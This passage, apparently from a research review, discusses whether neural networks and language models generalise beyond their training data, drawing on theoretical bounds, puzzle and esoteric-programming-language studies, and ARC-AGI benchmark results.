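The middle term measures how different the two sources are, using the rules that the learner could have chosen. Each pair of rules disagrees on some fraction of cases from P and some fraction of cases from Q. The largest gap between these two fractions, across all pairs, is half of d. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors on P and Q that any single rule can achieve.

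Suppose a spam filter gets 2% of office email wrong, and its owner wants to use it on personal email. Suppose also that the largest gap is 10 percentage points, and that the best single rule for both kinds of email would get 1% of office email and 2% of personal email wrong, which adds up to 3%. The filter's error on personal email is then at most 2% + 10% + 3% = 15%.

In Marcus's experiment, the bound guarantees nothing. For the last digit of the answer, the rules "copy it" and "always write 0" agree on every even number and disagree on every odd one, so half of d is 1 and the bound on the error is at least 100%. Yet λ is zero, because copying works perfectly on both even and odd numbers. The training data gave the learner no reason to choose copying over always writing 0.

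Such a bound is only an upper limit on error, so a high bound does not predict failure. A network that happened to learn "copy" would make no mistakes on odd numbers, but its bound would still be 100%. To prove that a learner must fail, theorists need a lower bound on its error, which requires an assumption about how it chooses among the rules that fit the training data. The value of d also depends on which rules are available to the learner. Convolution can reduce d without changing the training or test numbers, by excluding rules that treat the last digit specially.

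The bound is of little practical use for a large language model, even on tasks the model does well. Such a network can represent so many rules that there are almost always two that agree on P and disagree on Q. Wang, Liu and colleagues add in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) that a modern model has several training distributions, one for each stage. A coding request in an odd format may resemble the pretraining data but not the data used in later training on instructions. The model may then have the knowledge it needs and still fail to follow the request.

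The λ term does describe one kind of novelty that no amount of training on P can handle. If the rules of a game change and nobody tells the player, the same position has a different correct move, and no fixed strategy can be right both before and after. A person would also fail until the results revealed the change. But if the prompt states the new rules, the input is different, and one strategy ("follow the instructions given") can cover both cases.

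### Whether networks only interpolate

Critics often say that neural networks interpolate between their training examples and cannot extrapolate beyond them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) reaches the unexpected conclusion in its title by using the usual geometric definition of these words. A new point counts as interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the training points. For pins stuck in a board, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all of them.

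An image is also a point, with one coordinate for each pixel value. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points. That is roughly 51 points for 20 dimensions and about 11 trillion for 100. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions.

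Real images are not spread evenly, so the researchers also tested standard collections of photographs. For ImageNet, with a million training images, they used the 512 features that a trained network computes from each image. With ten of those features, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull, compared with 26% for 20 features and 1% for 30. They concluded that successful image models extrapolate nearly all the time, so extrapolation in this sense does not predict failure.

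Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepted the geometry but objected to the choice of space. A village on a winding road may lie between two towns when measured along the road, yet be well away from the straight line that joins them on a map. Bonnasse-Gahot thinks a network's internal activity follows a similar curve, so the hull has to be drawn in coordinates measured along that curve.

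To find those coordinates, he used a second network to compress the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer of small image classifiers. He then checked whether the original classifier still worked when he restored the 128 numbers from the compressed version. Eight numbers were enough, and sometimes four. In that smaller space, most test images lay inside the hull of the training images, and the better classifiers needed fewer dimensions. He also found that a test image's closeness to training images was a better guide than the hull to whether the network would classify it correctly.

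Balestriero and colleagues had warned that compressing data can create the appearance of interpolation. No corner of a cube lies inside the convex hull of the other corners, even in eight dimensions, but common methods for plotting such data in two dimensions make some corners appear to lie between others. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check answers part of this worry, because his compressed data preserved the information the classifier needed.

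So the claim that "networks only interpolate" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the space. It is false in the space of raw pixels and probably true for small image classifiers in the space defined by their own features. Critics can still defend the weaker claim that accuracy falls with distance from the training data, which is what Chollet calls local generalisation. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) takes the similar view that networks probably extrapolate poorly beyond the "latent manifold", the lower-dimensional surface on which the data lie. For a language model, distance from the training data is as hard to measure as familiarity is in Chollet's account.

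### Small errors in long answers

Yann LeCun, who helped to show that neural networks extrapolate in the geometric sense, has a different argument against language models. In talks since 2023, he has pointed out that a language model produces its answer one token at a time and that each token carries some risk of a mistake. If every token has the same probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, and the errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

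(1 − e)^n.

If each token independently has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 100-token answer has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of being correct. For 1,000 tokens, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. LeCun concludes that generating text one token at a time cannot work reliably for long answers, and he prefers systems that plan with a model of the world.

The arithmetic is correct, but both assumptions are doubtful. Errors are likely to cluster in answers to hard questions. Suppose a model makes no errors in 90% of its answers and has a 10% chance of error at each token in the rest. Its average error rate is still 1% per token, but about 90% of its 100-token answers will be entirely correct, not 37%.

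Many mistakes can also be corrected. A model that writes out its reasoning may detect a contradiction and go back, and an agent can run its code and read the error message. If checking catches nine errors in ten, the effective error rate falls to 0.1% and the chance of a correct 100-token answer rises to about 90%. Checking weakens the argument but does not defeat it, because at 1,000 tokens the chance is back to 37%. For very long tasks, checking has to improve with length. Wang and colleagues, who favour agents, concede that errors can compound over many steps and that reliable parts do not guarantee a reliable system.

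An experiment by Yang and colleagues helps separate compounding from other causes of failure in long answers. They trained small networks from scratch to evaluate nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. One network wrote all its working into a single sequence and could read everything in it, as a language model does in ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning. The other opened a separate context for each sub-problem, could read only that context, and passed back only the answer. Neither was trained on working longer than 595 tokens.

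| Length of the working, compared with the 595-token training limit | Single sequence | Separate contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| Over 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

A constant risk of error per token cannot explain the fall in the middle column. If the risk were constant, a network that gets 99.6% of answers right near the training limit would still get over 99% right at one and a half times that length. Its error rate per token must have jumped once the working grew longer than anything in training. Yang and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts. For instance, a network with access to all of the working may learn to copy a number from elsewhere in it that happened to match the answer throughout training.

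Separate contexts hide such clues, and accuracy dropped substantially only when some of those contexts also became longer than in training. Yang and colleagues prove a guarantee for this design that covers familiar sub-problems in new surroundings, but not new sub-problems. These networks were also tiny compared with commercial models, some of which already use separate contexts.

### When a rule costs less than a list

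The preference for short rules can also help a model generalise. In the example with 0s and 1s, the learner could just memorise a list of two strings. If the training strings had up to 100 digits, the list would need 50 entries, while the rule would be no longer than before. As the data become more varied, the list should eventually become longer than the rule, and the learner would then favour the rule.

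Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested this with the same two patterns that Marcus used with infants. Yukang Yang and colleagues (2025) had found parts of trained language models that represent a word's role in a pattern, whatever the word is, and Li and Webb wanted to know what makes such mechanisms appear.

Researchers trained networks with the same design as GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, on sequences of arbitrary words. A prompt might contain "dax wug wug", which follows the pattern ABB, and then "fep lorp". The correct next word is "lorp". If the prompt had begun with "dax wug dax", which follows ABA, the correct next word would be "fep".

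We can't tell from a correct answer how the network found it, so Li and Webb changed the network's internal activity. They first averaged its activity at the third word over many ABA prompts, and separately over many ABB prompts. Then they took a new ABA prompt, subtracted the ABA average from the activity at its third word and added the ABB average, without changing the words. If the network now gave the answer that ABB requires, it must have been using an internal marker of the pattern that did not depend on particular words. They call the share of prompts on which this works the flip rate.

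| What Li and Webb varied | Less variety | More variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 examples: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Size of the vocabulary | 50 words: 0%; 100 words: 5% | 500 words or more: close to 100% |
| Number of patterns, with 100 words | 2 patterns: 5% | 10 patterns: 95% |
| Share of words tied to one role | All words: near 0% | No words: 98% |

In the experiment in the last row, Li and Webb tied some words to a single role during training, so that they appeared only as A or only as B. They call the share of such words the role-token bias. When every word has a fixed role, a network can recognise the pattern by learning which group the third word belongs to, without comparing words. Networks trained this way scored close to 100% on ordinary test questions, where the shortcut works.

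Li and Webb then swapped the two groups at test time. With a vocabulary of 100 words and every word tied to a role, the networks failed. With much larger vocabularies, they succeeded however many words had been tied to a role. The argument about memorisation predicts this, because remembering every word's group takes little capacity for 100 words and much more for thousands. The success with larger vocabularies also bears directly on Marcus's experiment, because a word that has only been an A and now appears as a B is much like a 1 in a position that has only held a 0.

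Variety also affected how quickly the mechanism appeared. With 50 words, a network learned to answer correctly by another method, and its flip rate rose only after about six and a half times as much training. A far smaller network had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it could do the task. Li and Webb think the smaller network lacked the capacity for the statistical solution.

The design of the network mattered less than they expected. They removed several features of the transformer, the standard design for language models, and flip rates stayed at 90% or above. Even a plain network without attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer compare words, reached 100%, though it took about twice as long to learn the task. Marcus's networks were also plain, but they had separate inputs for each digit position. The attention-free network used the same learned description of a word wherever it occurred,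 so it had a little of the weight sharing that Mitchell and Bowers found so useful.

A second task gave similar results. The network read a sequence such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and had to answer "tall". The flip rate fell from 100% to 44% as Li and Webb tied more words to one role. With a vocabulary of five, it was 23%.

These experiments show that ordinary training can produce an abstract rule that nobody built in, but not how often this happens in large models, whose training data are far messier. The networks were small, had only some of the components of full-scale language models, and were trained on tasks that each had a simple underlying rule.

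The kind of variety matters as well. Adding a million photographs of cows on grass would not stop a model from using grass to identify cows, but adding photographs of cows on beaches and in streets would make that shortcut less reliable. Geirhos and colleagues likewise warn that a larger dataset does not by itself remove shortcuts. The training text for language models probably has more of the right variety for some skills than for others, and is likely to have the least for skills that people rarely write about.

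### Systems that can look for what they lack

These arguments all concern what a model has learned by the end of training. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent can escape some of a fixed model's limits. They define a "parameter coverage ceiling", beyond which no practical adjustment of a model's weights will produce good answers. They put questions that depend on missing information, such as yesterday's news or a private document, beyond this ceiling, along with tasks that need exact computation, such as multiplying very long numbers.

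The case of missing information is convincing. If a fact is neither in the training data nor in the material used to adjust the model, changing the weights can supply it only by luck. The case of exact computation is weaker, because it relies partly on experiments from 2023 and on theoretical limits that Wang and colleagues only sketch. A later model that writes out each step may handle much longer calculations.

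The system they propose judges whether and how a request is unfamiliar, chooses a response, uses outside resources when it needs them, and checks the result, starting again if the check fails. It would run a search for a question about yesterday's news, use a calculator for a long multiplication, and perhaps consult a human expert about an ambiguous medical case. They show formally that a model with such resources can handle everything it could handle alone, plus whatever the resources add. They call this "tautological by design", and the practical question is how well a system chooses and uses its resources.

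They concede that searches can return the wrong documents and that tools can give wrong results, but they think these failures are easier to inspect than a confident false statement from a model working alone. They also withdrew an earlier claim that agents make other approaches to generalisation redundant, because training data and network design shape the model before any agent uses it. They do not claim that any existing product fully meets their definition, which requires, among other things, that the system can update its own parameters as well as use outside resources. Most commercial models keep their weights fixed after training.

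Outside resources help less with Chollet's objection. When no document contains the answer and no existing tool does the job, an agent has to write a new program or run its own experiment, and it can't use a search engine or a calculator to decide which one to try.

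## Tests that change a familiar task in one respect

Researchers can check whether a model depends on familiarity by giving it the same problem in a common form and in a rare one. If both forms require the same reasoning, a model that has learned a general method should do about equally well on both. A large drop in performance on the rare form suggests that the model learned something specific to the common form.

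Changing a task usually makes it harder as well as less familiar, so either change could explain a model's lower score. One remedy is to test people on both versions. Suppose a model's score falls from 95% to 55% on the altered version, while people's scores fall from 95% to 75%. Only 20 points of the model's 40-point drop then suggest a weakness that people don't share. Most of the studies below have no human scores, which makes their results harder to interpret.

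### From invented commands to school arithmetic

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, the best-known early test of this kind, in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). It contains about 20,000 commands, such as "walk left twice", each paired with the actions that carry it out. They trained recurrent networks, a standard design for language tasks at the time, on a random 80% of the commands, and the networks got over 99% of the rest right. Lake and Baroni then removed every training command containing "jump" except the word on its own, and the best network got only about 1% of commands such as "jump twice" right. In another test, the commands needed longer sequences of actions than any in training, and the best score was about 21%.

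Lake and Baroni largely solved the "jump" problem in 2023, in *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-learning Neural Network*. They trained a transformer on many small practice problems in which the meanings of words kept changing, so it had to work out the current meanings from examples in its input. It then got over 99% of the "jump" commands right, although it still failed on sequences longer than those in training. So the 2018 failure with "jump" came from the training method, not from a limit on neural networks in general. Critics can reply that Lake and Baroni designed the practice problems to teach the skill they tested.

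Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues applied the idea to large language models in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They changed a background assumption in each of eleven familiar tasks. In chess, they swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops. In arithmetic, they asked for sums in base 9, which has no digit 9, so 16 + 25 is 42, not 41. GPT-4 was almost perfect at two-digit sums in base 10 and much worse in base 9. The researchers also asked simple questions, such as which number comes next in base 9, to check that the models understood the changed assumption. The models usually did better than chance on the altered tasks, so they had learned something general, but they did consistently worse than on the ordinary versions.

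Those models came out before developers began training models to reason at length, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. An agent that can run code can also handle base 9 easily, since Python converts a base-9 number with one short command. Whether a gap of this kind still exists may therefore depend on whether evaluators allow tools.

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates and generated new versions with different names and numbers. Many models did somewhat worse on the new versions, although the strongest lost very little. Adding an irrelevant remark to the problems lowered accuracy more, by up to 65%. In one problem, the task was to count the kiwis someone picked over three days, and the added remark was that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. OpenAI's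 o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, lost about 17 points with these remarks added, less than the others.

The irrelevant remarks did more than make the problems less familiar. School problems seldom include irrelevant details, so a reader may reasonably assume that the remark about small kiwis affects the answer. A careful adult would probably still count the small kiwis, but the study did not test people.

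### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, tested whether reasoning models had overcome these weaknesses. The researchers first looked at the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. Models did worse on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones. People had done better on the 2025 questions, which suggests that those questions were no harder, so the researchers thought the 2024 questions might have leaked into the training data.

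They then turned to four puzzles whose size they could vary without changing the rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to change places.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
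- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The main comparison was between models that reason at length before answering and similar models that do not. The pairs were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. For each puzzle size, the researchers collected 25 answers per model and checked every move with a simulator. The models without long reasoning did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, while the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, even though they had plenty of their 64,000-token allowance left.

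In another experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so the model only had to follow the steps. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size as when the method wasn't given. A failure to discover the method can't easily explain this, and they concluded that reasoning models are poor at exact computation.

Part of the collapse may reflect the length of the answers. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) derives how the shortest solution grows with the size of each puzzle. The Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. By the arithmetic in LeCun's argument, a model with a 1% chance of error at each move will solve about 73% of five-disk puzzles, 8% of eight-disk puzzles and almost no ten-disk puzzles. This looks like a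 sudden collapse on a graph, even though the model's error rate per move is the same for every puzzle size.

However, a constant error rate does not fit all of the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make over 100 correct moves with ten disks, but it went wrong before move 50 with twelve. It solved almost all five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few of the larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. This explanation, which they could not check, agrees with Chollet's view that familiarity matters more than complexity.

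Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment's design in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. The most damaging objection is that the Apple researchers marked models down for failing to solve River Crossing puzzles that had no solution. They used a boat with three seats for all the larger puzzles, which is too small for six or more pairs. This objection does not explain the failures with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved.

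Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it was stopping to save space. At about ten tokens a move, a list of moves for 13 disks would take some 82,000 tokens, more than the limit. But Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine disks, and a list of moves for eight takes only about 2,600 tokens. He attributes these failures to models stopping before the limit forced them to. That may explain some of the answers, but it can't explain an illegal move near the beginning.

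Lawsen then asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, whereas the full list of 32,767 moves would have taken over 300,000. He ran too few trials for a firm statistical result. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could produce the program from memory. Neither test shows whether a model can work out a method it has never seen, because Apple's requires long, exact execution and Lawsen's requires a familiar piece of code.

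*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated both of the disputed puzzles and found fault with both sides. When given only solvable versions of River Crossing, models could handle more than 100 pairs. But they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when the prompts let them solve it in stages, so output limits do not explain all of Apple's results.

The success with 100 pairs also shows that a puzzle's size is a poor measure of its difficulty. If the boat has four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeating this until everyone is across. Everyone travels with their own partner, so the rule about agents is never broken. This method takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs, yet it is easier to find than the 11-move solution for three pairs in a two-seat boat.

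These experiments show that the reasoning models of early 2025 often could not carry out a few hundred simple steps without a mistake, even when given the method. All the experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't establish how many disks a current model could manage.

### Training models from scratch

Some researchers get around the secrecy of commercial training data by training their own models, which gives them control over what is familiar.

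In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (August 2025), Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues changed a familiar task in one respect. They trained small language models on short strings of letters and two operations. One operation replaces each letter with the letter a fixed distance along the alphabet, and the other moves all the letters along the string by one or more positions. Each problem requires two operations in a row, and the model writes down the intermediate string before answering, as a larger model writes out its steps when it reasons step by step.

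A model got 100% right on the combinations of operations it had practised, but only about 0.01% when it had practised three of the four possible ordered pairs and was tested on the fourth. Models also failed on strings longer or shorter than those in training. A little extra training on the new combination quickly fixed the failure, but Zhao and colleagues regarded this as extending the range of tasks familiar to the model, not as real generalisation. They concluded that step-by-step reasoning is a "brittle mirage" that disappears outside the training distribution.

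That conclusion is too broad to draw from such small models. They were trained only on strings of letters and a few combinations, and Li and Webb's experiments suggest that so little variety favours memorisation over learning a general rule. A commercial model is trained on thousands of procedures combined in many ways. It might fail for the same reason on a truly unusual task, but an experiment with two operations can't show how unusual the task would have to be. Zhao and colleagues do establish that written reasoning steps don't prove a model has a general method, since it can learn to imitate the steps for familiar cases only.

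Keyon Vafa and colleagues kept the data the same and changed the question. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), they trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it could predict a planet's next positions very accurately. Isaac Newton explained such orbits with a single law. The gravitational force between two bodies is

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the model had learned something like this law, it should need little extra training to predict forces.

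The researchers gave the model some extra training on forces and then had a computer search for a simple formula that matched its predictions. The search found formulas that made no physical sense instead of Newton's law, and the formula changed with the sample of solar systems. The model seemed to have learned separate rules of thumb for different groups of orbits.

A second experiment suggests a reason. Vafa and colleagues trained models on the moves of Othello, a board game, and found that the models tended to treat different positions alike if they allowed the same next moves. A model that only has to predict legal moves can ignore other differences between boards without doing worse. A model can likewise predict orbits without representing force, just as Johannes Kepler accurately described the planets' paths decades before Newton explained them.

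The orbit model was built for one experiment, so a better commercial model does not overturn the result. The result shows that a model can predict accurately without having learned the underlying law, but it leaves open whether a model trained on more varied tasks, including questions about forces, would learn that law.

### The same problems in obscure programming languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), which first appeared in March, reports the widest gap of any recent study. Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 short programming exercises, ranging from adding two numbers to finding the longest rising sequence in a list. Models had to solve them in Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages, which programmers invented mostly as challenges or jokes.

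One of these languages, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of symbols that the computer can read in four directions. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Unlambda has no variables, and a program in Shakespeare reads like a play. In principle, each can express anything Python can. In May 2026, Sharma and Chopra counted 684,596 projects labelled Python on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, compared with 2,028 labelled Brainfuck and 11 labelled Shakespeare. AI companies also have no commercial reason to train models on such languages.

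Sharma and Chopra tested five models, including GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The prompts included full documentation for the language, but the models could not search the web or use tools. A program counted as correct only if it passed all six tests. In Python and JavaScript, the best models solved every problem. In the esoteric languages, the best score was GPT-5.4's 11.2% in Befunge-98, where it solved 9 of the 80 problems.

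To get that score, the model was allowed to revise its program up to five times, using feedback that showed how it had failed and what the expected outputs were. Without feedback, adding three worked examples to the prompt improved scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average. The models solved only a few of the easiest 20 problems in each language and none of the harder ones.

Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap mainly to how rarely the languages appear in training data. But the languages are also harder to use than Python. Python adds two numbers in one line, whereas Brainfuck has no built-in way even to read "12" as a number. Sharma and Chopra argue that the cause is rarity, not difficulty, because models have solved olympiad problems and made new mathematical discoveries. Those results show that models can solve hard problems in familiar forms, but not that a model trained on a lot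 of Brainfuck could write it easily.

The paper's figures also don't fully fit the rarity explanation. GitHub had 125 Whitespace projects and only 86 for Befunge-98, yet models did best in Befunge-98 and solved no problems in Whitespace. Something besides rarity must matter, perhaps how awkward it is to write a program entirely in invisible characters.

Tokenisation is one possible cause. A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, may treat a run of several spaces as a single token, so a model could understand Whitespace and still have trouble producing exactly the right spaces. Sharma and Chopra checked that current tokenisers can reproduce a correct Whitespace program exactly, so tokenisation does not make the task impossible, though it could still make it harder. The models often added visible text, such as an introduction in English, even when the prompt forbade it.

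Three months after the first results, the gap had almost closed for the best systems. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave coding agents the same problems in every language except Unlambda, which ran too slowly. The agents could edit files, run programs any number of times and keep their work from one problem to the next. They could submit up to three solutions per problem, and each submission returned only the number of hidden tests passed.

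Two of the models appear in both studies. For each, the table shows its best score in the first study, whatever the prompting method, and its score as an agent.

| Language | GPT-5.4, first study | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Kimi K2.5, first study | Kimi K2.5 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% | 0% | 31.3% |
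| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

The same model, GPT-5.4, went from failing almost everything to solving almost everything, so most of its low score in the first study reflected the test conditions. But tools helped Kimi K2.5 much less, so they can't be the whole explanation. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9% across the four languages, Sonnet 4.6 66.3% and Haiku 4.5 24.7%. Yet the six agents in the study were within 7 points of one another on SWE-Bench Verified, a common test of ordinary programming.

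The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code, a technique called metaprogramming that nothing in the prompt had suggested. When Opus 4.6 had to add two numbers in Brainfuck, it first wrote a 1,884-character program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced a 24,500-character program that passed every test. In Python, the agent could name memory cells and reuse pieces of code that worked.

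When Sharma and colleagues banned the technique, the number of Brainfuck problems Opus 4.6 solved fell from 64 to 27 out of 80, and the number GPT-5.4 solved fell from 79 to 29. Using JavaScript or Rust instead of Python preserved most of the benefit. Sharma and colleagues report that the ban made little difference in Whitespace and Shakespeare, because the agents could already write those languages directly.

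The 98.8% in Brainfuck partly reflects skill in Python, because the agents turned an unfamiliar task back into a familiar one and were much less successful when they wrote Brainfuck directly. But their generators would not have worked unless the agents had understood what each Brainfuck command does, and a human programmer would probably take the same shortcut. For most purposes, finding a way to make a strange problem manageable is a useful kind of generalisation. Even with the ban, GPT-5.4 solved 29 problems, compared with at most 5 in the first study.

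The weaker agents seem to have been unable to carry out the strategy. Written advice to use a generator hardly helped them. With a small library of working Python components that contained no solutions, Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 Brainfuck problems to 64, and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53. Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 even with the library. Allowing more test runs likewise helped mainly the agents that could learn from the results.

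Sharma and colleagues do not claim that these languages were strictly outside the training data. The agents may have seen some Brainfuck, or even Python programs that generate it. That possibility makes the agents' success weaker evidence of generalisation. It also makes the original failure weaker evidence that models can't solve problems outside their training distribution, because nobody knows how far outside it these problems were.

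### How people do on unfamiliar versions

People also reason less well when a problem looks unfamiliar. In an experiment that Richard Griggs and James Cox published in 1982, students saw four cards, each with a drink on one side and a person's age on the other. The visible sides showed beer, Coke, 22 and 16. The students had to choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Nearly three-quarters correctly chose the beer and 16 cards. When the cards had letters and numbers, and the rule was that a card with an A on one side must have a 3 on the other, nobody chose correctly.

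Few people would conclude that the students could not reason and had only memorised facts about bars, although the logic of the tests on language models might suggest it. Psychologists still disagree about why the drinking version is easier, partly because the two versions differ in more than familiarity. In the drinking version, students look for people who are breaking a rule, whereas in the abstract version they check whether a rule is true. Researchers have the same problem with language models, since it is difficult to make a task less familiar without changing anything else.

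Lake and Baroni's 2023 study is unusual because it also tested people. They saw a few examples of an invented language and had to work out new phrases, much as in SCAN, and got about 81% right. It would therefore be wrong to expect 100% from the network, but the 1% that the 2018 networks scored with "jump" was still a serious failure.

The programming studies have no such figure. One of the researchers wrote working solutions to most of the problems, using only the documentation and an interpreter. This shows that a determined person can solve most of them, but not how many of the 80 problems an ordinary programmer would solve, or how long it would take. The researcher could also test each program while writing it, as the agents could in the June study. A fair comparison with GPT-5.4's original score would require programmers to write Brainfuck without running it, and most would probably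 do very badly.

Time matters in the same way. Most adults can work out a sum in base 9 with a pencil and a few minutes, but would make many mistakes if they had to answer at once. A model that must reply immediately is closer to the person who has to answer at once. Chollet's claim that models cannot pick up a new skill on the spot is about what they can do with time to experiment, so a test of it should let both models and people experiment.

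Sharma and Chopra propose a better-controlled experiment in which researchers would invent a small programming language, keep its complexity fixed and vary how much of it a model sees in training. The language's difficulty could then explain little of any drop in score. Researchers could get the missing human scores by giving the same documentation, tools and time to programmers who had never seen the language.

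## The ARC-AGI benchmarks and what their results show

ARC Prize's ARC-AGI tests partly provide the experiment that the programming studies lacked. The designers invent every task, keep many secret and give the same tasks to members of the public. Chollet published the first version in 2019 alongside his definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. The first two versions use puzzles with coloured grids, and the third uses small games.

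### Grid puzzles

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of grids, usually about three. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and gets two attempts to apply it to a new grid. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a report on that year's competition.

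One possible rule is to remove everything except the largest shape. If that shape is red in the first pair, "keep the red shape" fits the pair equally well. The solver can discard that explanation if the largest shape in the next pair is blue and a smaller red one disappears. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper in which ARC Prize introduced the latest version.

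Chollet wanted to isolate the ability to infer a new rule from very few examples. Each puzzle therefore has its own rule and requires only "core knowledge" of objects, numbers and geometry, not language or factual knowledge. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize released in March 2025, has the same format but often requires several steps of reasoning. People need about five minutes per puzzle. ARC Prize lists human performance as 100% because at least two people solved each puzzle, but the average person scored much lower. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an average of 60%, and *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that ARC Prize's own technical paper implies about 53%.

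### How scores on the puzzles rose

| Date | System | Test | Score | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Winner of the first competition | ARC-AGI-1 | about 20% | not given |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 5% | not given |
| 2024 | Best result with test-time training | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% | not given |
| December 2024 | o3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% | within a $10,000 limit |
| December 2024 | o3 with 172 times the computation | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | not given |
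| April 2025 | o3, medium setting | ARC-AGI-2 | 3% | not given |
| November 2025 | NVARC, the competition winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | $0.20 per puzzle |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% | $2.20 per puzzle |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's harness | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% | about $30 per puzzle |

The 2020 winner used brute-force program search with hand-written grid operations. Language models made almost no progress for years, going from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024 (Chollet, quoted in Willison 2024).

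Two methods ended this stagnation in 2024. In test-time training, a program keeps adjusting a network's weights after it receives a new puzzle, using that puzzle's example pairs to adapt the network to it before it answers. The second method, used by OpenAI's o3, was to write out long chains of reasoning. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, which are meant to teach the format, but the test puzzles were not public.

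ARC Prize concludes that larger pretrained models were not enough. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that even the latest models of March 2026 did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they had to answer without reasoning at length. This supports the critics' claim about scaling if "scaling" means more pretraining, but not the broader claim that generative models can't solve such puzzles, because o3 was a generative model too.

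Progress on ARC-AGI-2 came largely from what ARC Prize calls refinement loops, in which a model proposes a solution, a program checks it against the example pairs, and the model revises it. ARC Prize (2025) verified that one such loop, built by the company Poetiq, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. By March 2026, the best systems had little left to gain on either set of puzzles, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

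### Games without instructions

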